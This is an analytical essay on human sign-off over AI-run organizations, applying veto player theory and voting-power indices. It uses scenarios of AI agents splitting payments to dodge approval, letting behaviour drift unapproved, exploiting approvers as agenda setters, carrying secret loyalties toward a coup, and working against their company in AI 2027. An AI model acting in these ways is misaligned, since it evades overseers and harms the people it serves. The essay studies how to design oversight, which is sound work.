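# Veto players and human sign-off over AI-run organizations: how the number of approvers shapes leverage and delay

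## What it means to require human sign-off in an organization run by AI

Human sign-off is a rule that an AI system may not take certain actions until named people have approved them. For example, a company that sells accounting software to small businesses might use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to write the software, answer customers, buy advertising and pay suppliers. Five people must all sign before the agents move more than a million dollars, release a product or change the written instructions they work under: the chief executive, the head of finance, the head of security, the company's lawyer and an outside director. The agents decide everything else by themselves.

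This company is an AI-run organization, meaning a firm, government agency or military unit in which AI systems do most of the work and make most routine decisions. A sign-off is a human approval required before a given action may go ahead, and an approver is a person or body whose sign-off the rule calls for. The company's rule requires all five approvers to sign off, so each can block a change alone. Political scientists would call each of them a veto player, meaning a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo (the policy or behaviour now in force). An approver need not be a veto player. If any three of the five signatures were enough, the agents could proceed without the lawyer's, so the lawyer could not block a change alone.

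The effect of a block depends on the default, meaning what happens if the approvers do not agree. If they cannot agree on a payment, the money stays in the bank, but if they cannot agree on new instructions, the agents keep working at full speed under the old ones. The company could instead have made the agents' authority to buy advertising expire every quarter unless all five people renewed it. One refusal would then stop the advertising instead of letting it continue.

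The status quo can also change without anyone's consent. Suppose the instructions tell the agents to persuade customers not to cancel their subscriptions. In January the agents offer a discount to anyone who asks to leave. By June they ask for three separate confirmations, and by autumn they answer cancellation requests late or not at all. This is drift, the gradual movement of an AI system's behaviour away from what its human principals (the people it acts for) want. None of these steps involved a large payment, a new product or a change of instructions, so none went to the approvers. Correcting the behaviour is harder, because it requires a new instruction and therefore five signatures.

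### Who wants reserved human authority, and why

AI companies have begun to write human authority into their plans. On 14 September 2026, for example, Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets behavioural boundaries for Microsoft's in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Microsoft wants the 37-page draft to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The reasoning goes back to Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a statement in favour of very capable AI that works within limits and tends to specialize, and against highly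 autonomous systems.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Any sign-off rule depends on models behaving this way. If the head of finance has not signed for a three-million-dollar payment, the agents must leave the bill unpaid, even though they could split it into four smaller payments that need no signature. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, so the document is evidence of what the company wants from its models, but not yet of how they behave.

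Microsoft worries that AI will escape human direction. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, describes a different risk, that AI will obey the wrong person. The paper starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and employees, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaces these people with personally loyal AI systems no longer needs their cooperation. One route the paper describes requires no other human's agreement at any stage. The chief executive of an AI company replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, some of which eventually run military systems.

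On this view, sign-off partly replaces the refusals that an ordinary workforce could have offered. An accounting company with four hundred employees has four hundred people who might refuse a fraudulent order or tell a journalist about it, while the AI-run version has five. Forethought's main recommendations would all spread control. Developers should audit their models for secret loyalties and share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, and governments should make sure that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. These recommendations do not settle how many people should have to approve a given action.

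Forethought also expects that a determined leader might dismantle safeguards while seeking power, and it puts more trust in safeguards that nobody can remove alone. In the accounting company, this makes the third reserved action the most important, because a chief executive who could rewrite the agents' instructions without the other four could also delete the million-dollar limit.

### A committee that ends up holding the power

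*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a small body of approvers over several years. The fictional company OpenBrain relies on an AI system, Agent-4, for most of its research. An employee leaks a memo with signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and the US government responds by creating an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. Government officials fear both the company's growing power and its AI. In one of the two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

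In this ending of *AI 2027*, the government then shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's main American rivals and brings their leaders onto the committee, which comes to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Any change to the Spec, the document that sets out how the AI systems should behave, now needs sign-off from the full committee. This rule creates ten to twenty veto players if each member must consent separately, but only one, the committee itself, if the members vote as a body. Members can also read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, so that none of them can get its help in plotting against the rest.

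These precautions protect the committee members from each other but do much less to protect everyone else. By 2028 the AI is superhuman and answers to the committee, and the summary of *AI 2027* labels this part of the story a committee takeover. The members let that year's presidential election run mostly fairly. When one candidate demands that Congress control the AI, the other replies that Congress would be too slow. *AI 2027* does not expect this arrangement to last. It predicts that the committee will eventually either give up its power or use the AI to keep it, and considers both outcomes plausible. The story is meant as a forecast, and *AI 2027* rejects many of the choices in it as policy. As evidence, it is worth no more than its writers' judgement, but it illustrates specifically how a group of approvers can check an AI system and each other and still be accountable to nobody outside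 the group.

The accounting company has the same problem on a smaller scale. Because the other four need the lawyer's signature, the lawyer could withhold it from a new product, even without objecting to the product, until they agree to something unrelated, such as a larger legal budget. If the five get on well, they could also agree to run the agents for their own benefit, with hardly anyone else inside the company to object.

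Adding approvers makes that sort of collusion harder, but it also gives more people bargaining power and makes the current course harder to change, even when it is a bad one. If fifteen people must sign, a fix to the cancellation practice fails when any one of them is unconvinced, is on leave, or earns a bonus from customers who never managed to cancel. In political scientists' spatial model, each added veto player can narrow the range of possible changes. How much an extra approver matters depends on who it is, since the same people may sit on several bodies, as with OpenAI's boards and its safety committee.

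### Approval before an action and review after it

Signing beforehand is only one way for people to supervise an AI system. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for operational measures that act before or during an action to prevent failure. It uses "oversight" for review after the event and for policy and governance work, which aim to detect failures, repair them or change incentives. The five signatures are a form of control. If the outside director also reads a sample of last month's payments, that is oversight, and the director cannot veto those payments because the money has already gone. The boundary is partly a matter of choice. An inspector who takes faulty goods off a production line is part of the control system if management counts the inspector as part of the line, and is otherwise an overseer.

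Reviewing actions afterwards works well where someone can undo the harm. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud, which a bank may be able to reverse even if it discovers it late. The accounting company can refund customers whom its agents overcharged, but it cannot retract customer records that the agents have published. That is a reason to require advance approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, although a late review of an irreversible mistake can still keep the company, or other companies, from repeating it.

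Advance approval also has limits, and they are severe in an AI-run organization. The approver has to understand the action and have time to judge it. Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, run too fast for anyone to step in. Others are too hard to understand. Manheim and Homewood doubt that a person can meaningfully oversee an AI system's changes to complex software in real time, because even its developers often cannot foresee what a change will do. A product release at the accounting company has this problem, since five people sign off on code that perhaps none of them has read.

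Human approval can become what Manheim and Homewood call a veneer, in which a person ticks a box in a process that was not designed to respect their judgement. Among the causes of failure they list boredom, alert fatigue and the gradual loss of skill. An approver in that position formally holds a veto but does not block anything. Manheim and Homewood therefore argue that a company cannot show meaningful supervision just by pointing to a human in the loop, and that it must name the risk and explain why this particular person would catch it with the information and time available.

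### Starting and stopping

Manheim and Homewood also quote a definition of control from the literature on company boards: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action." This covers both starting and stopping an action, but a rule that suits one can be disastrous for the other. If all five people must agree to start something, any one of them can prevent it, and if the same rule applies to stopping it, any one of them can keep it going.

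Suppose the agents have begun to charge some customers twice. If the company treats a halt to billing as a change of instructions, the halt needs five signatures, and a head of finance worried about this quarter's revenue can keep the double charges running by not signing. In *AI 2027*, a six-to-four committee vote was enough to slow the project. If the rule had required unanimity, any one of the four dissenters could have kept the project at its old pace.

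The obvious remedy is to let any one of the five stop the agents, which is quick but has drawbacks. A halt in the middle of a payment run leaves some suppliers paid and others waiting. A person who can shut down the whole company can also use that threat to bargain, and it is probably a stronger threat than refusing to sign for a single product. Much depends on who can restart the agents. If restarting takes all five signatures, the standstill becomes the new status quo, and any approver can prolong it by refusing to sign.

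### How much research there is to go on

Little published work seems to apply veto player theory directly to human sign-off over AI. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) use similar vocabulary in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. They want universities, funders and other institutions to hold legally protected vetoes over the transfer and deployment of AI research when there is a credible risk of, for instance, military use. The vetoes would come with appeals and protection against retaliation.

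An appendix to Sahoo and colleagues' paper contains a small model of why ethical review without a veto fails. Responsibility is divided among $n$ actors in a chain, each of whom coordinates with probability $\alpha$, and the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is $\alpha^{n-1}/n$. With the default values of six actors and a probability of 0.95, the share is about 13 percent. The model assumes that a binding veto raises the share to 100 percent, so it can't show how many people should hold a veto or what a holder might demand in return for not using it. Sahoo and colleagues do acknowledge that hostile actors could capture the veto.

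*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to each stage of building an AI system, beginning with whether to build it at all. The paper covers how to give many people's wishes due weight, which is a different problem from deciding whose refusal should be final.

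Most of the evidence therefore has to come from legislatures, companies, governments in financial crises and software projects, which have used similar rules and left a record of the results. This evidence applies imperfectly to organizations run by AI. A legislature votes on bills that people drafted, usually over weeks or months, while the accounting company's agents could put hundreds of requests, all written by the agents themselves, in front of the same five people in a day.

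## How each added approver narrows what can be changed

The accounting company's approvers disagree about how much advertising its agents should buy. Their positions can be shown on a line from 0 to 10, where each point is a monthly budget in millions of dollars. Each approver has an ideal point, the budget that person likes best, and likes other budgets less the further they are from it. Political scientists call this a spatial model. Tsebelis used one in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) to compare how easily governments with very different constitutions can change their policies, and built a general theory of political institutions on it in *Veto Players* (2002).

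An approver compares each proposal with the status quo. If the status quo is $q$, an approver with ideal point $a$ accepts a proposal $x$ when

$$|x-a| \le |q-a|,$$

which means that $x$ is at least as close to $a$ as $q$ is.

Suppose the agents now spend 2 million dollars a month, and a change needs the signatures of three people with ideal points at 5, 6 and 8. The approver at 5 accepts any budget from 2 to 8, because those budgets are at least as close to 5 as the status quo is. The approver at 6 accepts anything from 2 to 10, and the approver at 8 accepts any increase on the line. Only budgets from 2 to 8 are acceptable to all three. That range is the winset, the set of outcomes that all the required approvers would accept in place of the status quo.

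A fourth approver at 3 cuts the winset to between 2 and 4. This approver also wants to spend more, but prefers the current budget to anything above 4. A fifth approver at 1 wants to spend less, so no change can now pass. The agents go on spending 2 million a month, although four of the five approvers think that is too little. An extra approver at 7 would have made no difference, because someone whose ideal point lies between those of the others adds no constraint. Tsebelis calls this absorption.

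### Number, distance and cohesion

Tsebelis makes three general claims about the winset. The first is that adding a veto player never enlarges it. This follows logically, because if six people accept a proposal, any five of them accept it too. The claim holds for any number of issues, but the winset may stay the same size.

The second claim is that the winset shrinks or stays the same as veto players move further apart along the same line. On a single issue, the two most extreme approvers determine the winset, however many people sit between them. If the budget is currently 2, twelve approvers with ideal points between 5 and 6 could raise it as far as 8, while two approvers with ideal points at 3 and 9 could raise it only to 4.

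The third claim, from Tsebelis, is that when a veto player is a group, such as a finance committee that votes by majority and signs as one approver, it is easier to move from the status quo if its members disagree. For example, three legislators might set both a defence budget and a social security budget, so that each legislator's preferred combination is a point on a plane. If two votes are enough, some pair can agree to leave almost any status quo, because the three possible pairs want different things. If all three must consent, they cannot change any status quo inside the triangle formed by their preferred points.

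Tsebelis measures a group's internal disagreement by its yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line splits the members so that those on it, together with those on either side, make up a majority. If the yolk has radius $r$ and its centre is at distance $d$ from the status quo, everything a majority would accept lies within $d+2r$ of the centre. A single person's yolk has radius zero, so a head of finance whose ideal point is 4 away from the status quo would accept nothing more than 4 away from that point. A committee whose yolk has radius 1 and is centred at the same distance from the status quo might accept something 6 away from its centre. Disagreement has the opposite effect if the committee needs more than a simple majority. Tsebelis (2000) points out in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that members who agree with each other are then easier to move,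 because disagreement gives a minority within the committee something to block.

A large winset means that policy can change, but it may not. Tsebelis still uses the winset's size to measure how stable policy is. A small winset rules out large changes, and people may not bother with the small ones that remain if change takes time and effort.

### Requiring some of the signatures

The company could also require only four of its five approvers to agree, or three. Under such a k-of-n rule, at least k of n approvers must agree, and nobody holds an individual veto unless k equals n. Some approvers still matter more than others because their votes decide whether a proposal passes. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Krehbiel identifies these pivotal voters in the US Congress, where a bill often needs more than a simple majority. Supporters need three fifths of the Senate to end a filibuster, a tactic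 for delaying a vote indefinitely, and two thirds of both chambers to override a president's veto. Under these rules, the pivotal legislators' views are some way from the political centre. Krehbiel concludes that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

If five approvers of a budget have ideal points at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and all five must sign, no budget between 2 and 9 can change, because any increase makes the approver at 2 worse off and any cut makes the approver at 9 worse off. This range is the gridlock interval, the set of status quos that cannot change under a given rule. If four signatures are enough, the other four can overrule the approver at 2 or the approver at 9, and the interval shrinks to between 4 and 7. If three are enough, it shrinks to 5, the middle approver's ideal point. In general, for ideal points $a_1 \le a_2 \le \dots \le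 a_n$ and $k$ required signatures, where $k$ is greater than half of $n$, the gridlock interval runs from $a_{n-k+1}$ to $a_k$.

Requiring fewer than half of the approvers creates a different problem, because one group can reverse what another has just done. If any two of the five could change the budget, the approvers at 7 and 9 could raise it in the morning and those at 2 and 4 could cut it again in the afternoon.

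Absences make approval harder if the rule counts signatures against the full membership. Tsebelis cites the European Parliament, which for some purposes needs a majority of all its members. When a third of them are away, that majority equals three quarters of those present. In the accounting company, a four-of-five rule requires all four remaining approvers to agree whenever one is on leave. If the approver at 9 is away, the gridlock interval widens from 4–7 to 2–7.

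There is some evidence that these thresholds matter in practice. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many significant laws when different parties controlled the government as when one party did, which seems to count against the idea that veto players with different views block change. Tsebelis replies that the filibuster gives the minority party a say in both situations, so the two differ less than they appear to. He also cites the European Community's Single European Act of 1987, which let ministers decide by qualified majority many questions that had in practice required unanimity. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and member states completed the single market within five years. The single market was also a popular project with a deadline, so the voting rule was probably not the only cause.

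### Drift inside the gridlock interval

Gridlock preserves whatever is in force, including behaviour that nobody approved. Suppose the company sets no advertising budget and tells its agents to spend what growth requires. In January they spend 5 million dollars a month. Over the year they add purchases, none above the million-dollar limit, until they are spending 8 million a month. To reduce that spending, the company has to issue a new instruction, which requires sign-offs.

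Under unanimity, the approver at 9 blocks any cut, so an AI system that knew the approvers' ideal points could raise spending to 9 without any risk of correction. Under a four-of-five rule, the other four can overrule the approver at 9, but only if the approver at 7 agrees. The present budget of 8 is only 1 above that approver's ideal, so they would reject anything below 6. The company can therefore cut spending from 8 to 6 but not back to 5. If the agents had stopped at 7, it could not have cut spending at all. Only the three-of-five rule lets the approvers return to 5, because the middle approver and the two below can approve the cut without the others.

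The agents raised spending from 5 to 8 without a signature, but lowering it again requires several. Each additional approver with an extreme ideal point widens the range in which the approvers won't agree to correct drift.

This assumes that the present behaviour continues when the approvers disagree. Tsebelis notes that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", since something else may happen if they fail to agree. If the agents' authority to advertise expires every quarter, the budget falls to 0 without a new agreement, and the approvers compare each proposal with 0 instead of the 8 million the agents have been spending.

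| Signatures needed | Gridlock interval | Budgets that could replace 8 if spending continues by default | Budgets that could pass if spending stops by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 2 to 9 | none | up to 4 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 to 7 | 6 to 8 | up to 8 |
| 3 of 5 | 5 only | 2 to 8 | up to 10 |

Under unanimity, a budget that has drifted to 8 million can no longer survive, because the approver at 2 million would rather have no advertising than a budget above 4 million. Looser rules now make drift easier to keep, since three approvers could renew the 8 million budget over the objections of the other two. Strict approval rules therefore protect drift if spending continues by default, but make it harder to sustain if spending stops unless renewed.

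How much harm a stop does depends on the activity. The company can survive a month without advertising, but if its authority to send invoices expired, it might run out of money. The approvers would then accept almost any terms for starting again. They might still struggle to agree on which terms, because although all five prefer a budget of 2 to none, each can hold out for something better.

### Who writes the proposal

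A winset contains the proposals that could pass. Which one passes depends on the agenda setter, who writes the proposal that the approvers accept or reject. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this position in 1978, and later models usually assume, as they did, that the agenda setter makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agenda setter's best offer is the point in the winset closest to their ideal point.

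Suppose an AI system manages the accounting company, drafts all proposals and has an ideal point of 10. The budget is again 2 million, and the approvers' ideal points are again 5, 6 and 8. The AI proposes 8, the top of the winset, and all three approvers sign. The approver at 5 gains nothing but has no reason to refuse, because 8 and 2 are equally far from 5. If only the approver at 8 had to sign, the AI would propose 10 and get it.

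The approver at 5 therefore saves the company 2 million dollars a month without casting a veto. An added approver at 3 would hold the AI management to 4. Tsebelis makes the general point that the harder policy is to change, the less it matters who writes the proposals. This is the best argument for having several approvers when an AI system controls the agenda, because approvers who delay improvements also limit how far the system can push the company towards its own ideal point.

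A stopping default weakens this protection. If advertising ends without an agreement, the approver who prefers 5 million compares the proposal with zero and will accept anything up to 10 million. The AI management can then get its full 10 million from the same three people who held it to 8 million before. An expiring authority works better if the approvers can amend the proposal or write their own, so they don't have to choose between the AI system's draft and a shutdown.

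Approvers who cannot write proposals are in roughly the position of a US president. Tsebelis argues that Congress has the upper hand in lawmaking, even though the US system is called "presidential", because Congress writes the bills and the president can only sign or veto them. That is why presidents keep asking for the power to strike out individual items. The five people at the accounting company might want the same power over a long document drafted by AI.

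### A test on labour laws

The arithmetic follows from the assumptions, but whether real veto players behave this way has to be tested. In the best-known test, *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis, 1999) counted significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. The data came from an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law. The veto players were the parties in each government, and the theory implied that coalitions whose parties were further apart would pass fewer laws. Tsebelis also expected more laws from governments that lasted longer and from those that differed more from their predecessors.

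The data supported these expectations, but the effect was small. Ganghof (2003) notes in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that the most ideologically diverse government produced on average about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. Four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, account for much of the result, and without them the relationship is no longer statistically significant. Three of the four were in office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws.

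In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) repeated Tsebelis's analysis on a much larger scale. Tsebelis had 75 laws, whereas they collected about 5,600 reform measures on social, labour, economic and tax policy from thirteen West European countries over twenty years, starting in the mid-1980s. They identified the measures by coding more than a thousand Economist Intelligence Unit country reports and checking them against OECD reports. They then compared the number of measures in each country and year with the distance between the most extreme parties in government.

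They found no support for the theory across all types of government, but they did find it in minimal winning cabinets, coalitions that would lose their majority if any one party left. Among these, cabinets whose parties were further apart introduced fewer reforms. Tsebelis's own data showed the same pattern, with a significant effect only for this type of cabinet. A coalition with more parties than it needs can sometimes ignore one of them, and a minority government needs votes from parties outside it. A minimal winning cabinet needs the consent of all its own parties and no others.

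The accounting company's five signatures work in the same way, so this is the relevant part of the evidence. But it covers the number of reforms, not their size, and governments in these countries also responded to other things, introducing more reforms in bad economic times, for example. *Divided we reform?*, on welfare policy in US states from 1978 to 2010, even reports that a state was around 25 percent more likely to adopt a reform when different parties shared control than when one party held all of it. Its case studies suggest that the governor and the two chambers competed to propose policies.

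### Who really holds a veto, and how they use it

Ganghof considers it common sense that people use vetoes to pursue their interests, but he objects that researchers can too easily make the theory fit. They have to decide who holds a veto and what each holder wants, and they usually infer what people want from the behaviour they are trying to explain. In his example, a British government made concessions on pension reform although it could formally act alone. One scholar explained the concessions by splitting the executive into several veto players. That may be right, or ministers may simply have realized that the original plan would cost too much.

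The labour-law test has a related weakness because it relies on experts' placements of parties on a general left–right scale, which may not reflect what those parties wanted from a law on working hours. Ganghof suspects that researchers would have blamed the scale and kept the theory if the test had failed. He therefore regards Tsebelis's work as a coherent framework that can be tested only with further assumptions about preferences.

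Preferences can also change. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, many other countries did the same, including Australia and New Zealand under left-wing governments. An earlier study had found smaller cuts in countries with more than one veto player. Ganghof argues that the US cut changed what finance ministers believed about high tax rates, and that if it also changed the minds of other veto players, their number should hardly have mattered. His own evidence suggests that the number did not matter. Something similar could happen in the accounting company if all five approvers saw proof that the agents were wasting the advertising money. Their ideal points might all fall at once, and a correction that is impossible in the model would become easy.

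In other cases, people with the same goals want different policies. German parties and constitutional judges agree in principle that different kinds of income should be taxed equally. But parties also have to think about elections and the budget, so they almost always prefer exceptions, while the court considers what it can defend in law. The court became an important veto player on taxation even though parties choose its judges. For the same reason, a chief executive who picks a like-minded lawyer as an approver may still face a real check.

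Approvers with the same ideal point may not be equally demanding, either. Ganghof proposes a "sacrifice ratio", the greatest distance from the ideal point that a veto player will accept, divided by the distance between the ideal point and the status quo. Tsebelis's model in effect sets this ratio at 1, so an approver accepts even a tiny improvement. An opposition party may have a lower ratio, because voters tend to credit the government for any reform the party helps to pass. If the budget is 2 million, an approver whose ideal is 5 million and whose ratio is 0.6 accepts nothing more than 1.8 million away from that ideal, so the AI management can get only 6.8 million instead of 8 million. A small coalition party may have a ratio above 1 and accept policy slightly worse than the status quo to stay in government. Similarly, an approver with an ideal of 5 million whose bonus depends on getting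 things done might have a ratio of 1.5 and approve up to 9.5 million.

The model also leaves out bargains across issues, because Tsebelis assumes that veto players weigh every issue equally and make no side payments. Ganghof points out that without this assumption, even many veto players could easily agree if they cared about different things. The lawyer who withholds a signature until the legal budget goes up is trying to make such a bargain. If the others agree to the increase, the veto moves money to the legal department instead of blocking the product.

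A veto that blocks too much may not last. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) find that countries are more likely to weaken or abolish restrictive veto institutions, such as powerful upper houses, when the governing parties do not usually control them. Governments can also bypass a veto. When President Mitterrand of France refused to sign ordinances from a right-wing government, the government put the same measures to parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

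### When another veto player helps reform

Gehlbach and Malesky (2007), in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, argue that adding a veto player can lead to more change. They accept that this cannot enlarge the winset, but say the new veto player may also write the proposals and may choose a point in the winset farther from the status quo.

Suppose one person both writes and approves the advertising budget and prefers it to be 5. If the budget is currently 2, this person moves it to 5. Now the company adds a second approver, who prefers 8, and lets that approver write the proposals. The second approver proposes 8, and the first is just willing to accept it because 8 is as far from 5 as 2 is. The budget moves by 6 instead of 3. This larger move is possible only if both approvers want to move the budget in the same direction. If the budget were currently 6, the first approver alone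 would cut it to 5, but the two together would leave it at 6.

Gehlbach and Malesky tested the idea on 24 countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union after the fall of communism. Early on, most politicians agreed that they had to move away from state socialism and disagreed mainly about how far and how fast. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development scores these countries each year on eight kinds of economic reform. Gehlbach and Malesky averaged the scores, rescaled them from 0 to 100, and compared the change in the average in each of 282 country-years with a measure of how many veto players the country had.

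Unreformed economies with more veto players changed faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in the measure was associated with about two more points of change a year, roughly half the average. The effect weakened as reform advanced and turned negative at a score between 43 and 51, depending on the model. It turned negative later for popular reforms, such as opening up trade and privatizing small shops, than for contested ones, such as restructuring large enterprises. This pattern fits the argument well, but Gehlbach and Malesky inferred agreement from the stage of reform and did not observe who set the agenda in each country. They controlled for wealth, democracy and distance from Western Europe, but countries with more veto players may have differed in other ways.

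The exception probably does not help an organization in which an AI system writes every proposal. Adding a human who can only sign or refuse does not change who sets the agenda, and the winset stays the same or shrinks. The human would also need the right to draft proposals. If spending has drifted to 8 million, an AI management that prefers high spending may never propose a cut, but a human approver with drafting rights who wants a large cut could propose the lowest figure that the others will accept.

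Gehlbach and Malesky also doubt that an organization must give up decisiveness (the ability to change course when needed) to gain resoluteness (the ability to keep to a chosen course). If the people who most want reform control the agenda, several veto players can allow a reform and then make it hard to reverse. Their later article, *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010), adds that multiple veto players can weaken special interests that profit from half-finished reforms. At the accounting company, however, extra approvers make a reform harder to reverse only if the reversal needs signatures. Five approvers can stop anyone from formally restoring the old advertising budget, but the agents could still return to it one small purchase at a time.

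## Measuring an approver's power: the European Economic Community's Council, 1958–1972

The winset depends on what each approver wants, which a company may not know when it writes a sign-off rule. People change jobs, and next year's proposals may concern something nobody has thought about yet. Voting researchers have therefore tried to measure how much power a rule gives each person, whatever that person's views are. One of their standard examples is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (the forerunner of the European Union), where six governments voted on common policies from 1958.

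France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other governments in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because each of the other five had an even number of votes.

A voter in this position is called a null player. The accounting company could create one by accident. Suppose it gave the chief executive, the lawyer and the heads of finance and security two votes each, gave the outside director one, and required six of the nine votes. The director would be on the list of approvers but could never affect a decision. If the company required seven votes instead, the director's vote would decide the outcome whenever exactly three of the other four approved.

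### Two ways of counting

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed one measure of voting power in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). The measure treats the governments as declaring their support one at a time, in random order. The pivotal government is the one whose votes bring the total to 12. If the order is Belgium, France, Luxembourg, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, the total runs 2, 6, 7, 11, 15, so Italy is pivotal. France is pivotal in 168 of the 720 possible orders, which gives it a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.233.

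The Penrose–Banzhaf index does not depend on the order in which members vote. Lionel Penrose, a British statistician, proposed it in 1946, and the American jurist John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. A member's index is the fraction of the other members' possible vote combinations in which its own vote decides the outcome. For Belgium, the other five governments can vote in 32 ways. Belgium decides the outcome when the supporters among them have 10 or 11 votes, which takes two large countries and the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg. This happens in six cases, so Belgium's index is 6/32, or 0.1875.

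In general, take every group of other voters that would fail without voter $i$ and succeed with $i$. If there are $\eta_i$ such groups among $n$ voters, and $s$ is the number of voters in a group, the Shapley–Shubik index $\phi_i$ and the Penrose–Banzhaf index $\psi_i$ are

$$\phi_i=\sum \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}, \qquad \psi_i=\frac{\eta_i}{2^{\,n-1}},$$

where the sum runs over those groups.

| Government | Votes | Share of votes | Shapley–Shubik | Penrose–Banzhaf |
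|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.3125 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 0.118 | 0.150 | 0.1875 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley–Shubik values add up to 1, but the Penrose–Banzhaf values need not, because each is a separate probability.

*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) explains that the two indices rest on different ideas of power. The Penrose–Banzhaf index measures a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes. The Shapley–Shubik index comes from the theory of bargaining games and estimates the share of a fixed prize each voter can expect if the winners divide it.

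Influence can also be valued in money. Suppose you will gain £1 million if the Council passes a proposal and lose £1 million if it doesn't, and you have no idea how any government will vote. Felsenthal and Machover's formula implies that controlling France's vote is worth £312,500 to you, Belgium's £187,500, and Luxembourg's nothing.

The sociologist James Coleman thought the idea of a prize suited only unusual cases, such as a party convention whose winners hand out jobs to their supporters. Most votes decide whether a group will do something, and the members cannot divide up the consequences as they like. A sign-off can involve either kind of decision. When the accounting company's lawyer judges a product on its merits, the lawyer's power is influence over whether it goes ahead. If the lawyer holds out for a larger legal budget, the approvers are bargaining over a prize. Felsenthal and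 Machover doubt that the Shapley–Shubik index reliably measures even power over a prize, because game theory has no generally accepted account of how more than two people bargain.

### Luxembourg's other sources of power

Luxembourg had more power than its score of zero suggests. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that the score covers only one of the treaty's voting rules, the one for proposals from the European Commission, the Community's executive body. In policy areas that did not require a Commission proposal, the Council needed 12 votes and the support of at least four of the six governments. France, West Germany and Italy had 12 votes between them but were only three governments, so Luxembourg could supply the fourth. Under this rule, Luxembourg had a Shapley–Shubik value of 0.017 and a Penrose–Banzhaf value of 0.031.

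The Council also needed unanimity to amend a Commission proposal, so Luxembourg alone could block any amendment, even though it could never block a proposal by itself.

The weighted votes mattered less in practice than the treaty implied. Every government had a veto during a transition period that lasted until the end of 1965. France boycotted the Council's meetings that year, and the compromise that ended the crisis in 1966 gave each government an informal veto by letting it insist on further negotiation when its vital interests were at stake. The Council in effect decided unanimously from 1966 until 1986, according to *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism* (Garrett and Tsebelis, 1996).

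Luxembourg also had close allies, having formed an economic union with Belgium in 1922 and later worked closely with both Belgium and the Netherlands. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* shows that if the three had settled their position by majority vote, with one vote each, and then cast their five Council votes together, Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik value would have risen from 0 to 0.1. Belgium and the Netherlands would each have fallen from 0.15 to 0.1, since Luxembourg could now join either one to outvote the other. Three approvers who agree on a common position before a meeting can change the balance of power in the same way, without altering the written rule.

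### A veto that only some members hold

In the United Nations Security Council, members whose consent is compulsory have far more voting power than the rest. The Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones, and a substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. If every member votes yes or no, an elected member is pivotal only when all five permanent members and exactly three elected ones come before it in the order. This happens in about 0.2 percent of orders, so an elected member's Shapley–Shubik value is about 0.002, compared with 0.196 for a permanent member.

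Until 1965 there were only six elected members, and a decision needed seven votes. The enlargement increased the elected members' combined share of power, but each became slightly weaker because more members shared it. The ratio of a permanent member's power to an elected member's rose from about 91 to 105, according to Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*.

The Council as a whole also lost some of its ability to act. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the original rules had nearly immobilized it and that enlargement made matters worse. The share of possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a proposal fell from 2.8 percent to 2.6 percent. These calculations exaggerate how hard it is for the Council to act because they treat an abstention as a no, whereas in practice a permanent member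 can abstain and let a decision through.

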